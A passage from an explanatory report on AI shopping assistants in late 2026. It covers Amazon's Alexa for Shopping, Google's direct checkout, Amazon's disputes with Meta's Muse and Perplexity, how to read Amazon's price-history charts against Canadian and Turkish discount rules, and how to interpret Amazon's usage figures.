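Google and Simons can do this because their systems exchange instructions using the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that Google launched with industry partners earlier in 2026. Without a standard, a store would need a separate connection to each AI service for each step, from showing a product to taking payment and handling problems afterwards. Amazon's Buy for Me instead fills in the checkout on the brand's website, much as a person would. That lets it work with shops that have built nothing for it, but leaves more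 room for mistakes, such as the orders for out-of-stock products that the sticker seller Chua had to cancel.

Google's approach limits shoppers to a short list of stores. According to its help page, the checkout is open only to selected merchants, who can apply if they meet Google's requirements, and covers eligible products in the United States, Canada and Australia. Toneguzzi (2026) reported in *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers* that wider access would come in 2027. Google plans a simpler version that retailers can switch on in Merchant Center, its service for managing product listings. It also plans to let shoppers use loyalty rewards at checkout, which would matter to regular customers of a chain like Shoppers Drug Mart.

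Google said its own research found that 59% of Canadian holiday shoppers planned to use an AI tool to help them shop. The figure is a poor guide to demand for direct checkout because it counts people who only want gift ideas as well as those who would let software pay.

For a shopper, the main difference between Alexa for Shopping and Google's assistant is that Amazon also runs the store. Amazon knows what the customer has bought before and can offer a far larger range than Google's first few partners. Google can in principle show a coat from one shop next to a cheaper one from another, and it has no stock of its own to favour. It is still not neutral, because it earns most of its money from advertising and can complete the purchase only in stores that have joined.

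Amazon has little reason to send shoppers to other stores. Le Recul, a site that checks the promises of AI products, tested the version of the assistant in France during the Black Friday sales. Its article *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (28 November 2026) reported that the assistant offered to find the best price but compared prices only within Amazon, while other shops sold some products for less. This was one small site's test in another country, and the Canadian version may do better, since Amazon says its shopping guides also draw on the wider web. Even so, someone buying a television in Canada would be wise to check the price in at least one other shop.

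### Amazon's rules for other companies' agents

Amazon was not among the first stores that Google named. Under its policy in late 2026, Amazon lets other companies' agents shop in its store only if they identify themselves and have Amazon's permission. It stated this policy in September, when it blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse.

Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, but Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began blocking the agent, and people who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

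Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps. She said that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On this view, Amazon can refuse to appear in Muse, as a restaurant can refuse to appear in a delivery app.

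Amazon also said that Meta had never told it Muse would enter the store and that the agent did not identify itself while browsing. It accused Muse of scraping account data and of apparently capturing and storing customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that passwords and payment details went into secure storage, where the agent could use them but not see them. The two accounts are compatible, because Meta can store a customer's password and still hide it from the agent. Amazon has no obvious way to check how well Meta does so.

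Meta could address the complaint about identification by having Muse announce itself, but that would let Amazon turn Muse away at once.

Amazon's last objection was that outside agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Some customers may prefer this. The objection is also hard to separate from Amazon's advertising income, because an agent that goes straight to a product skips the ads around it. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, less than analysts had forecast. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said outside agents were not the cause, which is plausible because few people use them so far.

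### The case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about whether a shopping agent enters Amazon's store as an independent business or as the customer's tool. Campbell (2026) reports in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* that the dispute became public in November 2025. The following March, a court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

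On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that order. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that when someone sends an agent to a website, that person, not the company that made the agent, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

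This fits badly with the comparison to food delivery. A delivery app lists restaurants and takes orders for them, whereas the court treated Perplexity's agent more like a browser, which nobody expects to ask a shop's permission. Both descriptions are partly right, because the customer owns the account and chooses to send the agent, but the company designs and runs the agent and may earn money from where it shops.

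On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider the ruling that lifted a ban on Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse anyway. The ruling did not require Amazon to open its store to every agent, and the company could still use technical means to keep one out.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin noted that both this complaint and the block on Muse relied on contract law instead of hacking law. The change makes sense after the ruling, because if the customer is the one visiting the store, the customer also accepted Amazon's Conditions of Use, and Amazon can argue that sending an unauthorized agent breaks them. The argument's weakness is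 that it accuses Amazon's own customers of breaking the rules.

*Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jassy told analysts on 29 October that Amazon expected to work with "horizontal agents", general assistants that shop across many stores. He thought few people used them yet because the experience was "still not great". He expected Alexa for Shopping to remain the main agent in Amazon's store, arguing that it already had each customer's purchase history, address and payment details. That is convenient for customers, but part of the advantage comes from Amazon deciding which competitors can access its store.

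The American ruling concerns American hacking law, and Canadian courts do not have to follow it. Someone who wanted an outside agent to shop on Amazon.ca would therefore need Amazon's permission or a Canadian court that agreed with the ruling about who is visiting the store.

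## A year of price history and how to check a discount with it

Blake thought price history could be the most useful of the functions that reached Canada on 12 November. It shows what a product has cost in Amazon's store over a chosen number of past days. Shoppers open it by tapping a link beside the price or asking the assistant. They can use it to check whether today's price is well below the usual one, as shops constantly claim in late November.

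### From 30 days to a year

The feature began in Rufus in 2024. My Amazon Guy's *Amazon tests native price tracking*, which cites a *Wired* article from that October, describes a line chart of the previous 30 days' prices that also indicated whether the current price was the lowest of the period. RetailWire repeated *Wired*'s example of a LifeStraw water filter that cost $10 during an Amazon sale, supposedly half its original price of $20. The chart showed that the filter had cost as little as $14 within the past month, so the real discount was closer to 30% than to 50%.

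Chain Store Age reported that in November 2025 Rufus had 30-day and 90-day views of price history. Amazon announced the 365-day view on 1 May 2026, twelve days before it renamed Rufus. According to Tom's Guide's *Amazon just upgraded its 'price history' feature*, Amazon was rolling it out in the United States, Britain and India.

PYMNTS's *Amazon's Alexa Offers Customers 365-Day View of Price History* (2026) was almost certainly a late report of the May announcement, not evidence that Amazon extended the feature again in the summer. The article presented the longer view as news on 30 June, but it quotes the same sentences from Amazon that Tom's Guide had quoted eight weeks earlier.

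PYMNTS also obscured what Canadians had by listing Canada among the countries with price history right after describing the 365-day view. Gizmochina distinguished the two, reporting that customers in Canada already had price history but that Amazon was extending it to a year only in the other three countries. The longer view was therefore what was new in November, and Canadians who could previously look back about three months could now look back twelve. Amazon may have switched on the longer view for some of them earlier, since Gizmochina reported in May that it expected broader availability within weeks.

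Accounts differ on which periods of price history Canadians can choose. Blake, working from Amazon's email, gave 30, 60 or 365 days. Amazon's post on price history lists 30, 90 and 365 days. The middle option is probably 90 days, because Amazon updated the post four days after the Canadian launch and names Canada in it as one of nine countries. The 60 may come from Amazon's publicity material, where Amazon captions a sample chart for Bose headphones as showing price trends over 60 days.

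The updated post also claims that more than 100 million customers have used price history "hundreds of millions of times" in 2026. That is an average of fewer than ten checks per customer in ten and a half months. In May, Amazon said the average customer checked three times a month, which would come to about 30 checks per customer over the same period. The difference may be because most customers started using the feature late in the year, or because the May average counted only months in which a customer used it.

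### Checking a 25% discount

Suppose a coffee machine costs $100 on Amazon.ca for 330 days. On 15 October the price goes up to $140 and stays there for 35 days. On 19 November, the first day of Amazon Canada's Black Friday Week, the machine goes on sale for $105 with the label "25% off". The arithmetic is correct, since $105 is three quarters of $140. This is what a shopper would find in each view that morning:

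| View | Prices before the sale | How $105 compares |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $140 throughout | 25% below the only earlier price |
| 90 days | $100 for 55 days, then $140 for 35 | Above the price in September |
| 365 days | $100 for 330 days, then $140 for 35 | 5% above the usual price |

The 30-day view fully supports the label. The 90-day view already suggests that the label is misleading, and so would a 60-day view, which would show 25 days at $100. But a shopper looking at 90 days might reasonably wonder whether $100 was a late-summer promotion, and only the one-year view shows that it was the normal price.

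The 365-day chart is more useful just before Black Friday. On 19 November, the 90-day chart goes back to 21 August and misses the summer's Prime Day sale. The 365-day chart goes back to 19 November 2025, so it includes last year's Black Friday, which is probably the best comparison for this year's. By Cyber Monday, 30 November, the chart will no longer include last year's Black Friday.

Amazon suggests asking the assistant "Is this the lowest price recently?" For the coffee machine, the assistant could truthfully answer yes, because $105 is lower than any price in the previous 30 days, even though the machine cost less for most of the year. A label that Amazon uses on product pages has the same problem. *Strike-Through Pricing and Savings*, a help page for Amazon's American store, explains that "Lowest Price in XX Days" compares the current price with the lowest one in that period, so the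 coffee machine would qualify for "Lowest Price in 30 Days." Asking for the lowest price in the past year avoids this problem, but the chart is more useful because it also shows how long each price lasted.

The chart doesn't show why the price rose. The shop may have raised it in October to make the November discount look bigger. But if the manufacturer had permanently raised its wholesale price, $140 would be the new regular price, and someone who needed a coffee machine before spring would do well to buy at $105. The price history shows that the machine used to be cheaper, but it is much weaker evidence that it will be cheaper again.

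### When a Canadian shop can call $140 its regular price

Under section 74.01 of Canada's *Competition Act*, a shop that makes a claim about its own ordinary price must be able to show that it meets one of two tests. The volume test requires the shop to have sold a substantial volume of the product at that price or higher within a reasonable period. The time test requires it to have offered the product at that price or higher, in good faith, for a substantial period recently.

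The Act does not define "substantial". The figures come from the Competition Bureau's *Ordinary Price Claims* (2009), guidelines that explain how the agency enforces the rule but are not themselves law:

- **Time test:** the shop offered the product at or above the reference price for more than half of the six months before the claim.
- **Volume test:** more than half of the units sold in the twelve months before the claim went at or above the reference price.

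Both periods can be shorter for some products, such as seasonal ones. The guidelines are old, but the Canadian Marketing Association's *Pricing claims and practices* (2025) still gave its members the same threshold for sales. The wording of the Act has become stricter since the version that the Bureau reproduced in 2009, and it now requires the shop to prove its own ordinary price.

In the example, the reference price is $140. The machine cost that much on 35 of the 184 days in the six months before 19 November, or 19%, so the claim fails the time test by a wide margin. To pass, the shop would have had to raise the price to $140 by about 18 August and keep it there.

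If the shop had done that, the 90-day view would have shown only $140, and the claim could have been lawful. The 365-day view would still have shown about nine months at $100. A discount can therefore pass the test without being what most shoppers would call a bargain, and the longest chart gives them more information than the law requires the shop to provide.

Holding the higher price for long enough isn't sufficient, because the offer must also be in good faith. The Bureau considers, among other things, whether the product was openly available in reasonable quantities, whether the price made sense given the competition, and whether the shop expected people to pay it. A price chart shows none of these things, so a machine listed at $140 for four months with almost none in stock would look the same as one genuinely offered at that price.

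The volume test needs sales figures, which a price chart doesn't show. If the shop sold one coffee machine a day all year, 35 of its 365 sales were at $140, fewer than 10%, and the claim fails this test too. If it instead sold one a day until 15 October and ten a day afterwards, perhaps because the machine had become a popular Christmas present, 350 of its 680 sales were at $140, just over half, and the claim passes. The second case is unusual, because few products sell ten times as fast after a 40% price increase, but both cases produce the same price chart.

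Amazon does have the sales figures, and it uses them in a calculation that resembles the Canadian volume test but covers a much shorter period. In the American store, the "Typical Price" that it may cross out beside a discount is the median price customers paid over the past 90 days, leaving out limited-time promotions. The median is the middle price when all the purchases are ranked by price. If the coffee machine sold steadily, 55 of the 90 most recent purchases were at $100, and the Typical Price would be $100. If it sold twice as fast after the price rose, 70 of 125 purchases were at $140, and the Typical Price would be $140. A modest pre-Christmas rush could therefore be enough to produce the "25% off" label. Amazon can also calculate savings from a separate figure, the list price.

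A shop can also compare its price with what other shops charge. If a label does not make clear whose regular price it refers to, the Bureau's guidelines apply the tests to suppliers in the market generally. If most Canadian shops had been selling the coffee machine for $140, a comparison with that price could be acceptable even though this shop had charged $100 for most of the year. Shoppers can't check the market price with an Amazon price chart.

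The penalties are large enough to matter even to Amazon. A court can order a corporation to pay up to $10 million for a first order, or three times what it gained from the deception if that is more. If nobody can reasonably work out the gain, the alternative limit is 3% of the corporation's worldwide annual revenue. The authorities do not have to prove that the claim fooled anyone. The ordinary-price rule does not itself entitle buyers to refunds. But courts can order refunds under the Act's general ban on false or misleading claims, which may also cover a fake discount, as Mondaq's *The Competition Bureau Applies Strict Standards to Retail Price Claims in Canada* notes.

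For most customers, checking the chart before buying is more realistic protection than a legal case afterwards. The chart could also make cases a little easier to start. RetailWire, drawing on American reporting, noted that false discounts are illegal but hard to prove because a product's price is difficult to track accurately over time. A customer could send a screenshot of the yearly chart to the Competition Bureau, which would still need to find out who set those prices and how many people paid them.

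### What the line measures

Amazon's help page on Alexa for Shopping does not explain how the company compiles price history. The best available description is second-hand. According to Emplicit's *Amazon expands Alexa price history to 365 days*, Amazon's help material for sellers defines the price history line as the lowest Featured Offer price for each day or week in the chosen period. Several sellers often offer the same product on one page, and the Featured Offer is the one Amazon links to the main purchase button.

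This means the line can jump without any seller changing a price. Suppose one seller has always charged $100 for the coffee machine and another has always charged $140. When the first runs out of stock on 15 October, Amazon features the second, and the line rises to $140. If the second seller then cuts its price to $105, its "25% off" is accurate for its own prices and could easily pass the time test. The chart would be identical to the one in the original example. A shopper would correctly notice that the machine used to cost $100, but it would be a mistake to conclude that somebody had inflated the price.

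Because the line uses the lowest price of each day or week, it can also make short sales look longer than they were. In the seller forum discussion *Tracking product prices on Amazon using Amazon's own features*, one seller described running a 12-hour deal on a bestselling product every week. If the yearly chart has one point per week, every point would show the deal price, and the product would seem to have cost that little all year, even though it cost more 93% of the time. This makes the current price look worse than it is, which could leave a shopper waiting for a price that is available only 12 hours a week, but it would not help a shop disguise a fake discount.

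In *Suggestion!!! Label Prime Day prices on Alexa for Shopping price history chart*, another seller, Seller_9lJpo87X0RehK, asked Amazon to label such dips, giving the example of a product that normally cost $259.99 and fell to $223.19 for Prime Day. The seller argued that without a label, shoppers might mistake the lower price for the normal one and put off buying. Sellers benefit when people don't wait for sales, but the label would help shoppers too. An Amazon employee replied that the forum was the wrong place for the suggestion.

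Coupons are a more serious gap. When the seller with the weekly deal complained that buyers could now see the pattern, another participant suggested offering coupons instead, because they would not show up as dips. Amazon's help page for the assistant neither confirms nor contradicts this. If the participant is right, a product listed at $140 with a $40 coupon for most of the year would appear in the chart at $140. A later sale at $105 without a coupon would look like a discount, even though buyers had been paying $100.

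It is also unclear how the chart treats delivery costs. In *Alexa Price History TOTALLY misleading and false*, Seller_kWzASERYhgus6 complained that the history showed a product's price going up and down over 30 days and included a note about shipping costs added by the seller, although neither the price nor the shipping charge had changed. Another seller pointed out that the product had a $6.83 shipping charge. That explains the note about shipping but not the price changes shown, which might have come from a change of Featured Offer or an error. Amazon's representative asked for a support case and did not explain how the chart works. When sellers charge for delivery, the total at checkout is a better basis for comparing their prices.

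The line also leaves out prices at other shops, even though Amazon collects some of them and uses them to put pressure on its sellers. Amazon's *Product Pricing API and Notifications FAQ*, written for developers who build tools for sellers, describes a "Competitive External Price", the lowest price Amazon has recently found for the same or an equivalent item at another reputable retailer. An offer whose price plus shipping exceeds the competitive level may lose its place as the Featured Offer.

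### Records kept outside Amazon

Independent trackers were recording Amazon's prices long before Rufus existed. CamelCamelCamel, the one Blake mentions, charts the prices of products in Amazon's stores and separates Amazon's own offers from those of other sellers. SISTRIX's *Products* describes a tool that records the price in the Buy Box, the older name for the Featured Offer, and the seller there at the last check. The tool shows the past year by default, and older prices where it has them. For the coffee machine, the seller information could show whether one seller had raised its price or another had taken over the Featured Offer.

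Outside price trackers have weaknesses too. They usually check prices at intervals, and SISTRIX notes that the Buy Box can change several times a day, so they may miss a short sale. Gizmochina said that third-party tools sometimes had missing or inaccurate data, or did not work on every device or in every region. Amazon knows every price its store has charged and when it changed, so in principle its record should be more complete.

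Amazon earns money when the shopper decides the price is good, and it also decides what counts as a price, which products have a chart and how far back the chart goes. Outsiders cannot compare the result with Amazon's internal data. These choices matter even if Amazon falsifies nothing. The 30-day view of the coffee machine is accurate, but it would mislead someone who looked no further.

There is no evidence that Amazon alters the price history to make its deals look better, and it has good reasons not to. A false chart could be a misleading claim under the Competition Act, and RetailWire suggested that showing recent prices could improve the credibility of a store known for changing them constantly. Sellers' reactions are also somewhat reassuring. One wrote "I hate this new feature" because it exposed a regular discount, as an honest price record should.

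Still, a second record is worth checking for an expensive purchase. If CamelCamelCamel and Amazon both show $100 for most of the year, the shopper can be fairly confident that $105 is no bargain. If the two records differ, the cause may be a coupon, a change of seller or a missed sale, and it makes sense to find out which before paying.

Independent trackers need access to Amazon's prices, and Amazon will block outside software it objects to, as it did with Meta's Muse. It has much less reason to object to a price tracker, which sends it customers and does not log in to their accounts. But if it did block the trackers, Canadians could check Amazon's discounts only against Amazon's own price record.

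## The Turkish beta of November 2026

Customers in Turkey could use Alexa for Shopping before Amazon formally announced it there. On 6 November, Anadolu Ajansı's *Amazon Türkiye, e-Ticaret Standartları Endeksi'nin sonuçlarını paylaştı* reported that Amazon had recently opened the beta to all its customers in the country. The state news agency was covering an Istanbul museum event where Amazon presented a survey on online shopping. Burak Erdem, who runs Amazon Turkey, told the agency that the beta was already in service.

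The formal announcement came on 12 November, the same day as the Canadian one. Some newspapers reported it later. Temür (2026), in *Amazon’un alışveriş asistanı Alexa Türkiye’de*, presented the opening to all customers as news on 15 November, when they had already had access for at least nine days. In Canada, by contrast, the announcement came before the opening to all customers.

### Advice by chat

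According to Karahan, customers chat with the assistant to research products, compare options and get recommendations that suit their needs. Webrazzi's *Amazon'un yapay zeka destekli alışveriş asistanı "Alexa ile Alışveriş" Türkiye'de kullanıma sunuldu* (2026) lists the same three functions. Temür wrote that the assistant would help at every stage of shopping, from discovering products to comparing them, a range that does not include payment.

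The Turkish beta therefore appears to work at the lowest of the three levels, answering questions. Two weeks before the announcement, *Alexa, alışveriş listelerini yönetmeye başladı* (Küstür, 2026) had described to Turkish readers how customers in the United States could already manage lists, deliveries and subscriptions by talking to the assistant.

None of the Turkish reports mentions price history, a memory of the customer's preferences, or filling a cart, all of which Amazon put near the top of its American launch post in May. A short announcement can easily omit a function, but the beta most likely doesn't have price history. Amazon was running a November campaign in Turkey about honest discounts, and a chart of a product's past prices would have been the obvious thing to advertise with it.

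Amazon opened the beta to all customers, so it doesn't require Prime. Customers probably have to sign in, as they do in the other countries. The assistant has a Turkish name and works in a Turkish store, so it almost certainly answers in Turkish, though not necessarily well.

Turkish is a good test of the difference between searching by keyword and asking a question. It adds endings to nouns, and these can change the noun itself. For example, "kulaklık" means "headphones", but "of my headphones" is "kulaklığımın". Search software has to recognize these as forms of the same word before it can match a question to a listing. A language model trained on enough Turkish text can usually do this and interpret the rest of the sentence.

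### The beta in the Emirates

Amazon had released a very similar beta in the United Arab Emirates in September. It opened first to selected customers, and Amazon planned to reach the rest over the following weeks. The beta was free to signed-in customers. Amazon described its functions in nearly the same words it used for the Turkish beta but added examples, so the Emirati version is the best available guide to the Turkish one.

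A customer who knows nothing about air fryers can ask what to look for and get suggestions based on capacity, wattage and ease of cleaning. Someone choosing between two pairs of wireless earbuds can get a summary of their features, prices and reviews. The answers draw on Amazon's product information and customer reviews, and the wider web.

In the third example, a customer needs a present for a ten-year-old who loves science, and the assistant suggests popular, highly rated gifts suitable for that age. The American assistant may already have a nephew's age on record, but in the Emirates the customer has to supply the details.

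Amazon called the Emirati beta a first step and promised that in the following months the assistant would learn more about each customer's needs and connect with Alexa devices. Its promise in Turkey is vaguer. Erdem said the company would keep adding features, according to Gün (2026), in *Burak Erdem*.

### Who gets a beta

These are six of the launches up to December 2026. Amazon may have made the same change in other countries that had Rufus, such as Britain and Germany.

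| Date in 2026 | Country | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | United States | General launch |
| September | United Arab Emirates | Beta, selected customers first |
| By 6 November | Turkey | Beta, all customers |
| 11 November | Italy | General launch |
| 12 November | Canada | General launch |
| 13 November | France | General launch |

The date for Italy is the date of Sky TG24's report, *Alexa per lo Shopping arriva in Italia, cos'è e come funziona* (2026). Italians got much more than Turks did in the same month, including up to a year of past prices, help filling the cart, and suggestions based on earlier orders and conversations with an Echo. They also got price-drop alerts, which Amazon had so far only promised Canadians.

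Amazon's post on the Emirati beta does not explain why the country got a smaller version, and Erdem gave Anadolu Ajansı no reason for the Turkish one. The most likely explanation is that the shopping assistant has no Alexa+ memory to share in countries without Alexa+. By 29 October, Amazon had brought Alexa+ to 13 countries, including the United States, Italy, Canada, France and, most recently, Japan, but not to Turkey or the Emirates.

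Language could be another reason in Turkey, since Alexa does not seem to support Turkish. Language is a weaker explanation for the Emirates, where Alexa has supported Arabic since 2021 and many people shop in English.

Neither reason explains why the Turkish beta apparently lacks price history. Rufus could show past prices in 2024, before Alexa+ existed, and the feature needs only Amazon's own price records. Amazon has years of these for Turkey, where its store opened in 2018. It plans to bring Alexa+ to more than ten further countries in 2027, which may or may not include Turkey, but it could probably give Turkish customers a price chart without waiting for that.

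### The E-Commerce Standards Index

At the Istanbul event, Amazon presented the E-Commerce Standards Index, a survey of 2,530 people by the research company Veri Enstitüsü. Amazon Turkey commissioned the survey and so presumably paid for it. Medyaloji's *E-Ticaret Standartları Endeksi açıklandı* reproduced the press release, which says that Veri Enstitüsü carried out the survey independently and that the sample is representative of Turkey.

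Six days later, Amazon opened its announcement of the beta with the survey, as A24's *Amazon'un yapay zekâ destekli alışveriş asistanı Alexa, beta sürümüyle Türkiye'de* shows, and quoted Erdem as saying that Turkish consumers were strongly inclined towards shopping with AI. Fayn's *Amazon Türkiye araştırması* (2026), one of the longest press articles about the index, carries Amazon's logo and a paid-partnership tag.

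Erdem told Anadolu Ajansı that the Turkish customer was "very open" to AI, which is a generous reading of the survey behind the remark. In the survey, one in two online shoppers was open to AI-assisted shopping, and the rest were not open to it or not sure. About 69% of the sample had shopped online in the previous six months, so the online shoppers who were open to AI make up roughly a third of everyone surveyed.

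The result also depends on what people were agreeing to. Someone might welcome software that summarizes reviews but refuse to let it place an order, though both are AI-assisted shopping. Anadolu Ajansı's account omits the wording of the question and Veri Enstitüsü's interview method, which matters because an online survey tends to reach people who are comfortable with technology.

The sample can be compared with one outside figure. Fayn cites the Turkish Statistical Institute, which found that 60% of people in the country shopped online in 2026, the first time the share had reached that level. In the index, the share was 69%. The two surveys may cover different ages or periods, but the index's sample could also include too many online shoppers. If so, the figures for the whole population would be distorted more than those for online shoppers alone.

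A commissioned survey can be sound, and some of the results are unflattering to the industry. Haber7's *Türkiye’nin ilk E-Ticaret Standartları Endeksi açıklandı* (2026) reports that online shops scored 72% for their apps and websites and 68% for delivery, but only 57% for trust and consumer protection and 56% for prices and transparency. According to the press release, consumers care most about the areas with the lower scores.

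The results about Amazon deserve more caution. In the survey, 40% of online shoppers named Amazon as the brand that sets the standard for e-commerce. Among Amazon's own customers the share was 63%, so it must have been well below 40% among everyone else. Amazon's press release also did not include scores for Turkey's two big domestic marketplaces, Trendyol and Hepsiburada, so 40% could be a large lead or second place, particularly if people could name more than one brand.

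In the survey, 69% of online shoppers also said they would stay with a shop they knew and trusted even if an unknown one sold the same product for 10% less. This probably helps the Turkish companies at least as much as Amazon. But people don't always do what they say they would in a survey, and a 10% discount is more tempting on a phone than on a box of tea.

### What shoppers wanted from AI

The survey also asked what people would value most in an AI shopping tool. This is how the four leading answers compare with the beta:

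| What shoppers valued | Share | In the Turkish beta |
|---|---|---|
| Price tracking | 33% | Not mentioned |
| Warnings about authenticity and reliable sellers | 31% | Not mentioned |
| Finding a product faster | 27% | Yes, by describing it in the chat |
| Summaries of customer reviews | 27% | Not mentioned, but part of the Emirati beta |

The beta seems to meet the third and fourth wishes but not the first two. Amazon's press release says that shoppers mainly want AI to make buying easier and safer, not to give them more product recommendations, yet recommendations are one of the three things the beta offers.

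The gap between the top two answers, 33% and 31%, means little, because about 1,750 people in the sample had shopped online and even a perfectly random survey of that size could be off by about two percentage points either way. It is also unclear who chose from the list. If all online shoppers did, a third of them want price tracking, but if the question went only to the half who were open to AI, the share of all online shoppers is about a sixth.

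Price tracking would be the easier wish for Amazon to fulfill, since it already offers price history and alerts elsewhere. Erdem told Anadolu Ajansı that Amazon's flash deals change daily and don't last long, so customers should visit the store often. With price alerts, they wouldn't need to check as often, although Amazon might get fewer visits.

Warning shoppers about fakes and bad sellers is much harder than checking whether a message really came from Amazon, which the American assistant can do. The software would have to judge from reviews, returns and complaints whether a seller's perfume is genuine, and a mistake could ruin an honest business. Amazon also earns money from the sellers it would be warning people about. Turkish shoppers who doubt a bottle of perfume still have to check the seller's name and ratings themselves.

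### Discounts and the 30-day rule

Erdem told Anadolu Ajansı that customers wanted real discounts, not prices that go up and down or impressive percentages. Amazon's slogan for the November sales was roughly "real discounts, in defiance of inflated ones". According to Medyaloji, the company said it had deals on hundreds of thousands of products and the year's lowest prices on tens of thousands.

As evidence that people believe this, Amazon cites a separate 2025 survey by Veri Enstitüsü, in which 83% of respondents named Amazon as the online retailer whose discounts they trusted most. But the respondents were all Amazon customers, who were likely to favor Amazon already.

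Turkey's regulation on commercial advertising, as amended in 2022, requires a shop to calculate a discount from the lowest price it charged in the 30 days before the sale. For fruit, vegetables and other perishable goods, the shop uses the price immediately before the reduction. The shop has to prove that its claim is correct, and the Trade Ministry's Advertising Board can fine it if it can't. Turkey revises its consumer rules fairly often, so the current wording is worth checking in a dispute.

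Suppose the coffee machine from the Canadian example costs 5,000 lira for most of the year and 7,000 lira from 15 October, then goes on sale on 19 November for 5,250 lira with the label "25% off". The higher price has lasted 35 days, so the lowest price in the previous 30 days is 7,000 lira and the discount passes the Turkish test. The same claim would fail in Canada, where the time test normally covers the previous six months.

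If the shop had waited until 25 October to raise the price, the 30 days would still include some at 5,000 lira. The machine would then cost more than its reference price, and the shop could not advertise a discount. A shop that plans ahead can easily avoid this by raising the price ten days earlier.

For short sales, however, the Turkish rule is stricter than the Canadian one. Suppose a shop sells headphones for 2,000 lira and offers them at 1,500 for one day. If it repeats the offer two weeks later, 1,500 lira is the lowest price of the past 30 days, so the second sale doesn't count as a discount. In Canada, the shop could still compare the offer with 2,000 lira if it had charged that for most of the past six months. The Turkish rule should make it hard to advertise the same flash deal week after week.

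A 30-day price chart would suit this law well, because shops would usually have to calculate a discount from the lowest price on the chart. The exception is a page shared by several sellers, because each seller must calculate the discount from its own prices.

Shoppers would need to read a one-year price chart more carefully in Turkey than in Canada, because Turkish consumer prices rose by more than 30% in every year from 2021 to 2025, according to official figures. At that rate, a coffee machine that cost 5,000 lira last November would cost 6,500 this November without becoming more expensive in real terms. A shopper who remembered the old price might reject a fair offer. But a product that really is at its lowest lira price of the year is probably a very good buy, since most other prices have gone up. Amazon's claim about tens of thousands of such products is therefore bold, and its Turkish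 customers apparently can't check it with the assistant.

Amazon offers shoppers some protection against buying too early. Erdem said that if the price of a deal product fell further, the company would refund the difference as a gift card at the end of the campaign. This helps someone who buys a television on 10 November and sees it for less on the 25th, provided they want to spend the money at Amazon, but it doesn't compensate for a price increase made in October.

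Turkish shoppers can use price comparison sites such as Akakçe and Cimri, which chart past prices and cover many shops. These sites offer price tracking, which came first in Amazon's survey, and can show whether Trendyol or Hepsiburada sells the same product for less.

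## Evidence up to December 2026 on whether shoppers gain

Amazon's figures for its assistant cover customers, conversations and sales. A shopper gains if the assistant saves them time or money, or finds them a product they like better. Higher sales can be a sign of such gains, because people buy more readily from a shop that helps them, but sales also rise when bad advice leads a customer to buy a more expensive coffee machine.

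### What Amazon counts

Amazon reported that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. In July 2026, Jassy put the number at more than 350 million for the previous 12 months, according to Retail Dive, and by the end of October it was more than 400 million. Toneguzzi reported that Amazon, at the Canadian launch, described the 400 million as customers worldwide who had used AI-powered shopping assistance in its store, which could include uses other than conversations with the assistant.

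Amazon presumably counts someone who tapped a suggested question in January and never returned the same as someone who asks something every day. If it also counts people who see the AI answers that appear by default in search results, its total includes some customers who didn't mean to use the assistant.

Interactions are growing faster than users. Constantin reported that interactions rose 570% in a year, whereas active users had nearly doubled in the year to the second quarter. Customers may be asking many more questions, but moving the assistant into the search bar would also have raised the count.

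Amazon's more impressive figures are comparisons:

| Amazon's figure | What it compares | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% more likely to buy (2025) | Customers who used Rufus while shopping and those who didn't | People who are about to buy may ask more questions |
| 50% more spent per order (October 2026) | American users and non-users | People may ask about televisions more than about toothpaste |
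| Three times more purchases on the device (2025) | Alexa+ and the older Alexa | The first Alexa+ users may have been keener and had newer devices |
| Nearly $12 billion in added annual sales (2025) | Sales with Rufus and an estimate of sales without it | Some customers would have bought the products anyway |

The third figure also starts from a low base, since only about 2% of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice, according to leaked numbers from 2018. Three times as many purchases could still be few. Amazon doesn't give the number of purchases or indicate whether it compared the same households before and after they switched.

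The $12 billion is about 2% of what Amazon's North American and international businesses sold in 2025. It appears to be the latest total for added sales that Amazon has published. Smith (2025) explained in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* how Amazon arrived at an earlier estimate of $10 billion. Amazon uses a measure called "downstream impact", which links purchases to a conversation with Rufus for up to seven days afterwards. If a customer asks about running shoes on Monday and buys a pair on Saturday, the purchase could count.

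Amazon calls these sales "incremental", which should mean that they would not have happened without Rufus. Counting purchases within a seven-day window can't establish that, because a customer might have bought the running shoes anyway. Amazon would have to estimate and subtract such purchases, and Smith's account does not include Amazon's method for doing so.

### Why users can buy more when the assistant does nothing

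Suppose 1,000 people visit the store. Of these, 200 are ready to buy, and half of them do. The other 800 are browsing, and 5% of them buy something. The assistant changes nobody's decision, but people who are ready to buy have more questions, so 60% of them use it, compared with 10% of the browsers.

| | Users | Users who buy | Non-users | Non-users who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to buy | 120 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
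| Browsing | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| Total | 200 | 64 (32%) | 800 | 76 (9.5%) |

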